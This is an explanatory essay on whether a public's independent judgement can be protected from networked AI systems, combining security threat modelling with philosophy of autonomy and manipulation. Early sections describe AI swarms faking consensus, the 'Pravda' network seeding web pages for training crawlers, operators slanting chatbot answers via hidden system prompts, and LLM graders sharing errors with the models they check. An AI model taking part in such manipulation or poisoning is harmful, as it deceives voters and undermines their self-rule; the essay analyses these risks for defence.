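# Can a population's independent judgement be secured against networked AI systems?

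## What networked AI systems are, and why some say a public's judgement cannot be secured against them

Networked AI systems share a model, share an operator or read one another's output, so their influence on people is not independent. Examples include a chatbot that explains a tax referendum to ten million voters, and a thousand social media accounts that one campaign runs with the same software. Since the late 2010s, historians, political scientists and security specialists have debated whether a public that learns about the world through such systems can still reach its own judgement. Some writers hold that nobody can guarantee that it can, and that the methods used to protect a bank's computers do not work for protecting what people think.

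### The systems and the links between them

Most of these systems run on a language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict which words come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. Pre-training on text from across the internet gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training then shapes how it behaves, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. An operator, such as a newspaper with a chatbot on its site, can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. An agent is a model that uses tools such as memory and a web browser to pursue a goal with little supervision.

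The systems can connect in three ways. In the first, which has to be deliberate, one operator runs many accounts that look like separate people. When AI agents run these accounts, coordinate and adapt to replies, researchers call them an AI swarm. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that such accounts can produce a synthetic consensus, the false impression that many separate people agree.

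When many users rely on one model, a developer who alters its post-training, or an operator who edits its system prompt, changes the answer for every user at once. An accidental error spreads this way as fast as a deliberate one. Almost a billion people used general-purpose AI by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the number has grown since.

Models also learn from each other's output. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Outsiders can also influence models through the text they are trained on. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of web domains that few humans visit. The network appears to be aimed at the crawlers that collect training text. A claim planted there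 could appear a year later in the answers of a chatbot whose developer has no connection to the Kremlin.

A defence against one of these links may not work against another. Deleting fake accounts doesn't correct a popular chatbot's error, and switching to a rival chatbot doesn't help if both learned the error from the same pages.

### What it takes to secure an election

Security engineers begin by identifying the asset, the thing worth protecting. They then write a threat model, a description of who might attack it, by what route, with what means and why. They choose defences to match and state the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those defences in place.

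Suppose the asset is an election's vote count, and the threat is an intruder who alters the electronic records. In *Defending Democracies Against Information Attacks*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2019) recommend permanent paper ballots and random audits. If the intruder has altered one record in a hundred, and auditors compare 300 randomly drawn ballots with their records, the chance that they find nothing wrong is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. With 600 ballots it is about 0.2%. Auditors would have to check nearly every ballot to reduce the chance to zero, but they can calculate how much checking another 300 would lower it.

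Protecting the judgement that voters bring to the polling station involves the same steps, in the same order, as protecting the vote count. Someone has to define what deserves protection, map the routes by which AI reaches voters, measure how far it influences them, build defences (inside the models, on the platforms, among the voters and in law) and judge afterwards whether people chose freely. But while auditors can check a count against paper ballots, they have no record of a voter's uninfluenced opinion to compare with the one the voter now holds.

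### The claim in four premises

The case against securing a public's judgement draws on several writers, and it is easiest to examine as a list.

1. The influence arrives as ordinary speech, which a free society must let through. A firewall can drop traffic of a forbidden type. A post that warns that the new tax will close the village school is the same type of thing whether a neighbour or a machine wrote it. Democracies also live off argument: as Farrell and Schneier (2018), in *Information Attacks on Democracies*, point out, they use the disagreements in their population to solve problems. The detection of fake accounts tests this premise, because it can look at who is speaking and leave the content alone. So does the drafting of legal limits.

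2. The thing under attack is a human mind, which nobody can patch. When engineers find a hole in a program they send out a correction, and most copies have it within days. People learn one at a time, and they forget. How much this matters depends on the size of the hole, so the experiments that measure AI persuasion test the premise first, and trials of teaching people to resist it come after.

3. No agreed test separates an intrusion from a good argument. Both change a mind, and both may leave its owner pleased with the change. Developers already run into this. A monitor for manipulative output needs a definition of manipulation, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, and training a model to be truthful needs a definition of truth. The test here is philosophical: to say what makes a choice a person's own, and where persuasion turns into manipulation.

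4. A shared source makes errors common to millions. Give each of a million voters a 1% chance of being wrong about the tax, in either direction. If their errors are independent, about 10,000 people go wrong, but they nearly cancel out, and the typical imbalance is about a hundred. If one source misleads all 10,000 the same way, the imbalance is 10,000. The analysis of independence in groups tests this premise, together with the mapping of routes.

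If all four premises hold, no set of defences can guarantee that a public's verdict is free of intrusion. The premises about speech, minds and missing tests were equally true in 1900, and elections still went on. Most of what is new is in the premise about shared sources. Newspapers were shared sources too, but a rival editor could buy a copy and answer it, whereas a million private conversations with a chatbot leave no published copy to answer.

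There is also quantitative evidence for that premise. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company has announced any connection between them. More accurate models had more errors in common, even across companies, which suggests that progress may not make models more varied.

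AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 questions from the prediction site Metaculus to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running on the same model in a simulated prediction market had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, and that together they did no better than one agent alone.

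The evidence that models go wrong together does not show that people follow them. Spiro looked for such an influence in 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Human forecasts drifted towards the models' answers, but Spiro detected no separate influence of the models after allowing for the general drift towards the truth. The test was weak. It had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, it looked at forecasts from just a few months after the launch, and its subjects were skilled forecasters who beat the models comfortably. The result may not apply to a voter who asks a chatbot about the referendum the night before.

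### Harari: the hackable animal

The most quoted version of the claim comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In his *Atlantic* essay *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), he predicts that once somebody can manipulate human feelings "reliably, cheaply, and at scale", democratic politics will become an "emotional puppet show". Voting may continue as before while the public controls less and less. Part of his argument is that AI systems can be connected to each other. Two human drivers meeting at a junction can misread each other, but two connected self-driving cars are in effect one algorithm, and an operator could update billions of AI doctors in a split second.

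In a speech to the World Economic Forum, published as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, Harari (2020) gave an equation for the ability to hack humans: biological knowledge times computing power times data. He went on to say, "We are now hackable animals". The equation has no units and predicts no quantity, so it is better read as a list of ingredients. Biological knowledge looks less necessary now than it did then. Harari imagined biometric bracelets that track blood pressure and brain activity, whereas a chatbot works with words, and its users supply the data by typing. Evidence can settle one part of Harari's argument, which is whether humans can be hacked reliably.

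Harari had also linked hacking to free will, arguing in a *Guardian* article of September 2018 that people who believe in free will are the easiest to manipulate, because they assume that their choices can only come from themselves. The biologist Jerry Coyne replied within days in *Is belief in free will dangerous?* (2018), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True. Coyne agreed that people lack libertarian free will, the power to have chosen otherwise in exactly the same circumstances. But Coyne argued that liberal democracy does not depend on that power, since a strict determinist can support it on the practical ground that it has produced good societies. That argument still applies, but Coyne also thought the fear of hacking far-fetched, and later experiments are a better guide on that question than a judgement made four years before ChatGPT.

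The word "hackable" also conflates the metaphysical question of whether anyone could ever have chosen otherwise with the practical question of whether one voter's mistake makes the next voter's mistake more likely. The practical question has an answer even if determinism is true. Suppose physics fixes every vote in advance in two towns. People in the first town get their news from forty outlets with different owners and different faults, while everyone in the second asks the same assistant. Nobody in either town has libertarian free will, but one edited system prompt can swing the result only in the second.

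### Schneier: democracy as an information system

*Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (Farrell and Schneier, 2018) places the weakness in institutions. It applies computer security to a whole country, with threat models and attack surfaces (the points where an attacker can get in). It distinguishes common political knowledge, such as how elections work and who the parties are, from contested political knowledge, such as what the tax rate should be. A democracy needs broad agreement on common knowledge to fight productively over contested knowledge. An autocracy depends on its subjects not knowing how many others dislike the ruler. Farrell and Schneier therefore argue that the same disinformation stabilizes the Russian government and destabilizes the United States.

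They describe two attacks that follow from this. A flooding attack confuses citizens about what other citizens believe, and a confidence attack undermines trust in the institutions that count and represent them. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules and received more than 22 million. Most seem to have been form letters or written by software, and millions used people's names without their knowledge. The great majority of the remaining comments opposed the repeal, but Farrell and Schneier observe that the flood made officials less likely to treat these comments as evidence of what the public believed. The attack did not need to change anybody's mind about net neutrality to do damage. Harari's account of pressing people's emotional buttons leaves out this possibility.

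In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, a keynote speech to security professionals, Schneier (2023) describes government as a process that turns individual beliefs and preferences into group decisions and then corrects them through feedback. He adds that citizens form their preferences through learning, deliberation and negotiation. This makes their judgement awkward to protect. A database administrator protects records by stopping unauthorised changes, but an election campaign would fail at its purpose if nobody were allowed to change anybody's mind.

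Even so, Schneier's version is more hopeful, because institutions run on rules and legislators can change them. He complains that the rich and powerful profit from the loopholes and keep them open, but that is a political obstacle rather than a fault in human biology. Farrell and Schneier also warn that exaggerated alarm about a democratic system can damage public confidence in it. If the danger is in fact modest, telling voters that their judgement cannot be protected does some of the damage an attacker wants to do.

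### How much risk remains

Security engineers can answer the claim that a public's judgement cannot be secured by saying that they never promised certainty, and that the useful question is how much risk remains. Schroeder and colleagues, who take the danger very seriously, want defences that raise the attacker's costs and the chance of discovery, and do not aim at "foolproof prevention". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends several layers of safeguards and expects some incidents to get past them. Imperfect defences can still be worth having, as locks are even though they don't prevent every burglary.

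This answers the absolute form of the claim but not a harder version, because the ballot audit had two advantages that may not carry over. One is that its errors were easy to calculate. Two filters that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they miss the same attacks. Kim and colleagues found something close to the second case when they used language models to grade other models. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, since they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. A platform that uses one language model to catch another's output has to account for such shared errors.

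Suppose support for a tax falls by three points in the week before a referendum, and investigators find that half the voters had discussed the tax with the same chatbot. Some of those voters learned something true and changed their minds for good reasons. To say how many did not, the investigators need an account of what makes a choice a voter's own.

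## Deciding what makes a choice a person's own

Philosophers call a choice autonomous when the person making it acts on their own motives and reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) divides the conditions for autonomy into two groups. Competency conditions cover the ability to think clearly, control oneself and avoid systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions cover whether the desires and values behind the choice are the person's own. Most of the disagreement is about authenticity, as is much of the worry about elections, because an attacker who can change what voters want doesn't need to impair their ability to think.

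The same entry distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of an independent adult who can speak for themselves, from ideal autonomy, a freedom from all distortion that few people, if any, may achieve. An election can require only basic autonomy, because a test that nearly every voter fails can't identify the voters an attacker has influenced.

Take a voter, Nora, who means to support a local tax and then decides to vote against it. She could get there in several ways:

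- **The true article.** She reads a newspaper article which shows, correctly, that the tax would force the village school to close.
- **The slanted assistant.** For months she asks a chatbot she trusts about prices, buses and schools. Its operator has used the system prompt to make it bring up the tax's costs and leave out its benefits.
- **The fake neighbours.** In her village's online group, thirty people write that they are voting against the tax. One campaign runs all thirty accounts.

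Nora ends up equally convinced in each version, and equally glad she changed her mind. Anyone defending an account of autonomy has to explain what is wrong in the versions with the assistant and the neighbours, or accept that nothing is.

### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's answer, first published in 1971, begins with the fact that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also want to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt calls the craving a first-order desire. Someone who wants a particular first-order desire to move them to act has a second-order volition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Frankfurt's view is that a person acts autonomously when a second-order volition endorses the desire they act on, whatever caused either of them. An addict who hates the craving but gives in to it does not act autonomously. Scanlon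 explains that, on Frankfurt's terms, an addict who is happy with the craving acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug, but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that the craving is the desire the addict wants to act on.

Nora passes Frankfurt's test in every version. She wants to vote against the tax, and she wants that desire to decide her vote. Frankfurt considers only how her desires are arranged when she acts, which is the same whether she read an article or met a crowd of fakes.

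Critics first objected that if a first-order desire needs a second-order one to make it Nora's own, the second-order desire seems to need a third, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that the series stops when a person commits to a desire wholeheartedly, without reservation and with no reason to go on deliberating. This fairly describes how people stop deliberating, but it doesn't help against an attacker, who might produce the wholeheartedness too. In *Manipulation*, Todd (2013) imagines neuroscientists who control a man called Jones through a chip in his brain. They give Jones the desire to rob a store and, with Frankfurt's theory in mind, the desire to have that desire. Jones now acts from the will he wants to have, so Frankfurt would have to say that he robs the store freely.

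Frankfurt accepted results of this kind. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) quotes him as writing that a choice's autonomy and freedom "do not depend on the origin of the conditions" that lead to it. The position is consistent and has some plausibility, since everybody's values came from somewhere. But it is useless for protecting an election, because an attack that left all its victims wholehearted would not count as an attack.

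Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar hierarchy in the 1970s, added a condition that deals with Jones. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), Dworkin held that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them, and that the process of identifying must meet procedural constraints. This second requirement, called procedural independence, is that influences on the process must not make it "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice, *Personal Autonomy*, 1999).

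The word "alien" is a problem because it is close to what the theory set out to explain. It is unclear whether the assistant interfered with how Nora decides what to care about, or only with what she believes about the tax. If it only changed her beliefs, she still identifies with the motive of keeping the school open and reached that motive by herself, so she may meet Dworkin's condition. She may fail it if months of answers about costs have taught her to think of public spending as waste. Vice goes further and argues that some people satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions and are still clearly not autonomous.

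### Values that arrive overnight

The most careful tests of whether the origin of a desire matters come from the debate about free will. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists believe that people could be free and morally responsible even if determinism is true. Their opponents answer with stories in which a manipulated person meets every condition that compatibilists set and still doesn't seem responsible.

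Alfred Mele's best-known story, as De Marco and Cyr retell it, has two killers. Chuck once had mixed feelings about his cruelty, but he deliberately trained himself to be wholehearted about it and has now killed a man. Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with Chuck's but leave her memory intact. She wakes with a desire to kill her neighbour George, which surprises her. She examines the desire, finds it fits her values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon.

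Sally and Chuck now have much the same motives and the same ability to reflect on them, yet many people judge that Chuck is responsible and Sally is not. Perhaps people judge this way because the murder horrifies them. Mele's reverse version tests this explanation. The manipulators give Chuck Sally's kindness, and he does charitable deeds. Many people would also refuse him credit, so the origin of a value seems to matter even when the value is good.

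According to Weimer's *Beyond History* (2009), Mele's own account of what went wrong has two main parts. Sally acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, and as a result she is practically unable to shed it. Nora's case is much milder. The assistant's answers influence her through her reasoning, although they weaken her capacity for informed reflection, which is one of the capacities Mele has in mind. If a friend showed her the system prompt, she could probably drop her new opinion by the evening. If this were the only test, her vote would most likely still be her own in all three versions.

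Derk Pereboom's four-case argument moves in small steps from an extreme case to an ordinary one. In each case, Professor Plum kills a woman named White for selfish reasons.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and the egoistic reasoning leads him to kill.
2. Manipulators programmed Plum in advance to reason this way.
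3. Plum grew up in an egoistic society that trained him to reason this way.
4. Plum reasons this way in an ordinary deterministic world, with no manipulators.

Pereboom holds that no two neighbouring stories differ in any way that matters to responsibility. If Plum is not responsible when somebody presses the button, he is not responsible in an ordinary deterministic world, and neither is anybody else.

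Some compatibilists give a soft-line reply, which looks for a difference somewhere along the series. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025), for example, argues that direct control by the button undermines Plum's intentional agency itself. But whatever difference soft-liners find, a critic can write a new story without it. If they object to bypassing, the critic can turn to Mele's story of a goddess who never touches the adult agent's mind. She creates a zygote knowing that the adult it grows into will perform a certain act thirty years later.

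Hard-liners accept that the manipulated person is responsible. McKenna defends this reply in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* and considers the soft line ill-advised. McKenna takes Pereboom's stories in reverse order, starting with the ordinary deterministic world, where a fair-minded inquirer should be undecided about whether Plum is responsible. If nothing relevant changes between the stories, the inquirer should stay undecided about all of them, including the one with the button. McKenna also appeals to new parents and religious converts, some of whom report radical changes in their values that they neither foresaw nor controlled, though hardly anyone concludes that a father's love for his baby isn't really his.

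Anyone who sees a difference between Sally and Chuck has to give up the idea that fully endorsing an implanted desire is enough to make it one's own. Frankfurt avoids this conclusion by denying the difference, but few people will want to agree with him when they think about Sally. We can ask whether Nora's vote was her own without first settling whether she deserves blame for it. De Marco and Cyr report John Martin Fischer's suggestion that people's reactions to manipulated victims are really reactions to lost autonomy. Fischer thinks a person can lack autonomy and still be responsible.

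A person's choice can also stop being their own without anyone manipulating them. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is as sweet as Sally until a freak electromagnetic storm over her house makes the same change in her. If Sally's new values are not her own, it is hard to see how Natalie's could be. An unintended slant in a chatbot might then threaten a voter's autonomy as much as a planned one.

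But Nora's months with the assistant look more like growing up in Plum's egoistic society than having somebody press a button. Intuitions are much weaker in that kind of case, since every voter grew up in some society and picked up its opinions. A rule strict enough to disqualify everything Nora absorbed from the assistant might also disqualify most of what she learned from her parents.

### Learning where a desire came from

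John Christman starts from that problem. *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) points out that nobody is self-made, with a complete will that came out of nowhere, so Christman looks at how people relate to the causes of their desires. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes Christman's original test. A desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. The lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

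Mele replied with the case of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides, after careful thought, to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the experience. She approves of every step in the process that gives her the craving. Later she decides that the experiment is too dangerous and wants to stop, but she can no longer control the craving.

In a later version, Christman (2005), in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, imagines a woman devoted to revolutionary activity who discovers that her devotion exists only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disavow the cause on learning this, her devotion was not autonomous. A trait is a person's own if they would not feel deeply alienated from it when they considered it in light of how it arose. They must also be able to change the traits that do alienate them, and this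 condition deals with Alice's case. Disliking a trait's history is not enough to make the trait alien, and Christman gives the example of someone who thinks their upbringing was too restrictive but still accepts how they turned out.

This gives sensible answers for Nora. When she hears that a sound article changed her mind, she doesn't mind. When she sees the system prompt, she may say that she no longer knows what she thinks about the tax, in which case her vote against it was not her own. Or she may be furious with the operator and still vote against the tax, because nothing the assistant left out matters to her as much as the school. She could react either way to learning about the fake neighbours. Two voters with identical histories can get different verdicts, which seems right, because one might keep a choice that the other would disown.

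The strongest objection, from Weimer, is that the person will respond to the history with their present mind, which a manipulator may have changed. If Sally learns about the psychologists, she will judge the news by Chuck's values and may well be delighted. Paul Benson made a related point about a college student who spends a lot of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the fashion industry's standards. She would not have resisted those standards even if she had watched them take hold.

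Christman rules out reflection distorted by factors such as drugs, torture, intimidation or an education that severely limits a person's chances to ask questions. Months of one-sided answers about a tax are a far weaker influence than anything on that list. The test therefore works well against shallow influence, such as the thirty fake neighbours, but badly against influence that slowly changes the standards a voter would use to judge that influence.

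### Responding to reasons

An outside standard would avoid the problem of the corrupted judge. Frankfurt (2005) placed the ultimate source of practical authority in the will, not in reason. Philosophers who disagree equate autonomy with a set of abilities, above all the ability to recognise reasons and act on them. Bernard Berofsky, for example, describes a capacity to choose deliberatively, rationally and "objectively". For Susan Wolf, the relevant reasons include moral ones. In her example, JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, grows up to endorse his father's values completely. Wolf argues that JoJo is not free, because his upbringing has destroyed his capacity to tell right from wrong.

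Nora draws sensible conclusions from what she hears, so a test of reasoning capacity alone would count her choice as her own in all three versions. Pereboom stipulates that Plum, too, responds to reasons.

A stricter test would be whether Nora's opinion would have been different if the facts had been different. If the tax had posed no threat to the school, a newspaper that checks its facts would not have run the article, and Nora would still support the tax. The assistant would have stressed the costs anyway, because its operator told it to. The campaign's thirty accounts would have posted the same messages whatever her real neighbours thought. In those two versions, her vote depends on what an operator wanted and hardly at all on the tax. This test comes closer than the other accounts to explaining what seems wrong with both.

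The strict test has drawbacks, however. Weimer reports that Mele rejected accounts that rest autonomy on reasons outside the person, because they depart too far from the root idea of self-rule. People are entitled to vote for poor reasons, such as opposing a tax because they dislike the mayor's appearance. A government that could discount such votes would be judging the arguments against itself. The strict test is safest when it applies only to plain matters of fact, such as whether the neighbours exist.

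### The conditions around the voter

Relational accounts also consider the voter's relationships and social conditions. Feminist philosophers developed these accounts in reaction to an ideal of the autonomous person as a self-sufficient loner, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. In some accounts, parents, teachers and friends help people develop the abilities that autonomy requires, and oppression can stunt those abilities. Others make social conditions part of the definition of autonomy. Marina Oshana holds that autonomous people have actual power over the choices that direct their lives, so a slave isn't autonomous no matter how clearly the slave thinks. Susan Brison holds that autonomy requires a wide enough range of significant options at the time of the choice.

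On accounts like these, whether Nora's choice was her own depends on what other sources she had. If she could also read two newspapers and go to a village meeting where most people turn out to favour the tax, she had a real chance to correct the assistant or recognise that the crowd was fake. If the assistant is her only source of news, her choice may not be her own even when its answers are honest. The same may be true of someone who reads the true article in a village with only one newspaper. Relational accounts connect a single voter's autonomy with the shared sources that lead a whole group to make similar errors.

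The common objection to these accounts is that they disqualify too many people. Someone can decide freely and rationally to live under strict limits, and an account that denies autonomy to everyone in that position is no longer neutral about how to live. Uma Narayan writes about the women of a Sufi community in India who live in relative seclusion and wear the veil. They acknowledge that this limits their education and mobility, but they also value the standing it gives them. Narayan objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". She would count a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious impairment or outright coercion. Nora is autonomous throughout by that minimal standard, which protects her only from officials who think they know her mind better than she does.

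| Account | True article | Slanted assistant | Fake neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement by higher-order desires | Her own | Her own | Her own |
| Procedural independence | Her own | Unclear: did it change how she decides what to care about? | Unclear, for the same reason |
| No bypassing that leaves her stuck | Her own | Her own, unless she can no longer drop the view | Her own, almost certainly |
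| Historical test | Her own | Not her own if she would disown the view on seeing the system prompt | Not her own if she would disown it on learning who ran the accounts |
| Capacity to respond to reasons | Her own | Her own | Her own |
| Opinion depends on the facts | Her own | Not her own | Not her own |
| Social conditions | Her own if she had other sources | Not her own if it was her only source | Her own if she could check with real neighbours |

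### Handing one's judgement to a better adviser

Nora might also skip the reading, ask the assistant how to vote and follow its advice. Suppose she knows it predicts the effects of local taxes correctly nine times in ten, while she is right only six times in ten. Is she acting autonomously if she lets the assistant decide?

The philosophical literature approaches this through Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites his guests and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. Andrea Westlund observes that on Frankfurt's account the wife may well be autonomous, because she defers wholeheartedly. Susan Babbitt, however, argues that habitual servility has come to define the wife's sense of self, and that the concept of autonomy does not apply to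 such a self. Westlund herself proposes that people can be freely committed to subordinate roles as long as they are answerable to others for the commitment, meaning they can respond when asked to justify it.

Unlike the wife, Nora has aims of her own. She wants the school to stay open and her bills to stay low, and she asks the assistant which vote serves those aims, much as a patient consults a surgeon. Most procedural accounts would count her choice as her own, because they place no limits on what an autonomous person may choose. This becomes more doubtful when she also lets the assistant decide how much the school should matter compared with the bills, because that leaves little of the judgement that could be hers.

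Alice's heroin experiment suggests a further condition, that someone who freely decides to defer must remain able to stop. After five years of asking the assistant about everything, Nora may have lost the habit of forming opinions, and she might be unable to stop even if she thought she should. Her trust also needs evidence from outside the assistant, such as a comparison of its past predictions with what happened to the village's budget. If she relies on its own account of its record, she doesn't know that it is the better judge. So deference to a better adviser can be autonomous if Nora sets the aims, has independent grounds for her trust and can still withdraw it. If a million voters each meet those conditions with the same assistant, they still share its mistakes.

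### What a defender can observe

A defender of the referendum cannot observe whether a voter is wholehearted. Voters can report it, but Nora would report the same thing in all three versions. The defender also cannot observe whether an influence was alien to her or has changed the standards by which she judges. Asking her what changed her mind is not much more reliable. Christman reviews psychological evidence that people routinely misidentify their own motives and look for flaws in evidence that shows them in a bad light.

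An investigator with access can, however, establish facts about the route by reading the assistant's system prompt, comparing its answers with the public record, and finding out whether thirty neighbours exist. Investigators can also count a village's independent sources of news and check whether anyone threatened the voters. These observations help in applying the relational accounts and the test of whether an opinion depends on the facts, but they don't show what any particular voter thought of the influence.

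Christman's historical test falls in between, because researchers could run it as an experiment. Suppose 1,000 voters turned against the tax after months with the slanted assistant. Researchers choose 500 of them at random and show them the system prompt, and tell the other 500 nothing. A week later, 450 of the uninformed voters still oppose the tax, compared with 300 of the informed. The disclosure therefore led about 150 of the 500 informed voters, or 30%, to drop a view they would otherwise have kept. The experiment doesn't identify which voters these were, because about 50 of the 200 informed voters who dropped the view would have dropped it anyway.

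The 30% could be too high or too low. Some voters may switch back out of anger at the operator, when they would have kept their new opinion on calmer reflection. Others may keep theirs because the assistant has changed what they care about, as the psychologists did to Sally. For quick and shallow influence, such as a fake crowd in the last week of a campaign, the second error is probably small, and the experiment would be worth running.

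Even a reliable figure would not entitle anyone to discard votes. Christman distinguishes two grounds for letting people speak for themselves. One is that they know their own minds best, and the psychological evidence counts against it. The other is that in a democracy they have the standing to say what they value, however imperfectly they know themselves. Nora keeps that standing even after months of slanted answers. The experiment would give her and the other voters a reason to reconsider the tax before polling day, and investigators a reason to examine the operator.

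## Telling manipulation from persuasion

An investigator who has read an operator's system prompt still has to decide whether the operator asked for manipulation or ordinary campaigning. Persuasion and coercion are fairly easy to recognise. Persuading someone means offering reasons they can think about, and coercing them means removing options until only one sensible course is left. People usually reserve the word manipulation for things like guilt trips, flattery, scare stories and half-truths, but philosophers have not agreed on what these have in common.

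Defenders of a referendum need some way to tell manipulation from persuasion, because they have to stop certain messages and leave the rest alone. They will let through the campaign they were meant to stop if their definition of manipulation is too narrow, and take down a parent's angry but honest post about the village school if it is too broad.

### Influence that gets round reason

One popular definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses the target's reasoning. A subliminal advertisement, if it worked the way people imagine, would make viewers want a drink without thinking about it. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised by Robert Noggle, 2026) notes that popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate the power of such techniques. A definition modelled on them would also exclude most of what people call manipulation, since a person still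 deliberates while a friend nags them or makes them feel guilty.

Gorin gives a clear counterexample in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*. A medical researcher needs terminally ill patients for a drug trial. He tells them, truthfully, that the new drug often has serious side effects and that in an earlier study it extended life for twice as long as the standard drug. He doesn't mention that this means two months instead of one. The patients reason about what he tells them, as his plan requires, but he has still manipulated them.

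Loosening the definition to cover any influence that isn't rational would make it too broad. It would include graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, and dressing up for a job interview, which tells the employer little about how the candidate usually looks. Counting suitable emotions as rational would exempt the pictures, but then somebody would have to decide which emotions are suitable, and the definition was supposed to settle that.

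Massimo Renzo proposes instead that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. This account fits the drug trial, because the researcher worsened the patients' reasoning without bypassing it. It is harder to apply to a referendum, where the two sides disagree about what the good reasons are.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. This explains why people who later find out they were manipulated feel "played".

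Under this definition, a psychiatrist who advertises to visitors on a health website isn't manipulating them, but the same advertisement becomes manipulative if it goes only to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when they are likely to feel worst. Susser and colleagues argue that digital platforms are well suited to this sort of influence because they collect data on people's weak points, adapt to each user and become so familiar that users stop noticing them.

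But some manipulation is done openly. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects several cases from other philosophers. In one, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, an employee drinks in front of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic and keeps offering her drinks. He openly wants her to relapse and lose a promotion to him, and she does. Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021) discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential election, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion. A voice insinuates that Barry Goldwater, Lyndon Johnson's opponent, was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite the advertisement as a textbook case of manipulation, though it is hard to find anything deceptive in its appeal to fear.

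Susser and colleagues suspect that most open cases are failed attempts at manipulation, in which somebody tried to hide the tactic but couldn't. That may be true of a clumsy salesman, but the employee with the drinks hid nothing and got what he wanted.

Klenk also objects that, on this definition, a trick doesn't count as manipulation if the victim happens to see through it. Governments might then teach the public to spot tricks and take no action against the people who use them. This objection is weaker than the examples, because the definition still allows defenders to act against attempted manipulation, as police do against attempted burglary.

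### Trickery and pressure

Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that manipulating someone means trying to lead them astray. On this account, people try to meet certain ideals in their beliefs, desires and emotions. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone away from these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. Noggle compares this to lying, since someone who says something they believe is false has lied even if it turns out to be true.

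The definition covers true statements used to mislead. Suppose Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit over the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may soon lay people off. The reminder is accurate, but Jack brings it up because Jill is easier to bully when she is anxious. But a speaker who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves is not manipulating the listener.

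Surprisingly, it follows that sincere people can't manipulate. Noggle accepts that a racist who stirs up fears he shares does not act manipulatively, although he may be doing something worse. In a referendum, a fanatic and a cynic could send voters the same terrifying post, and only the cynic would be a manipulator. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to know how afraid each sender thought voters should be and already were, and what each expected the post to do. Noggle admits that this is very hard to find out, and therefore recommends relying more on people's guilt about their own manipulation than on blame and punishment, but guilt is little help against a hostile government.

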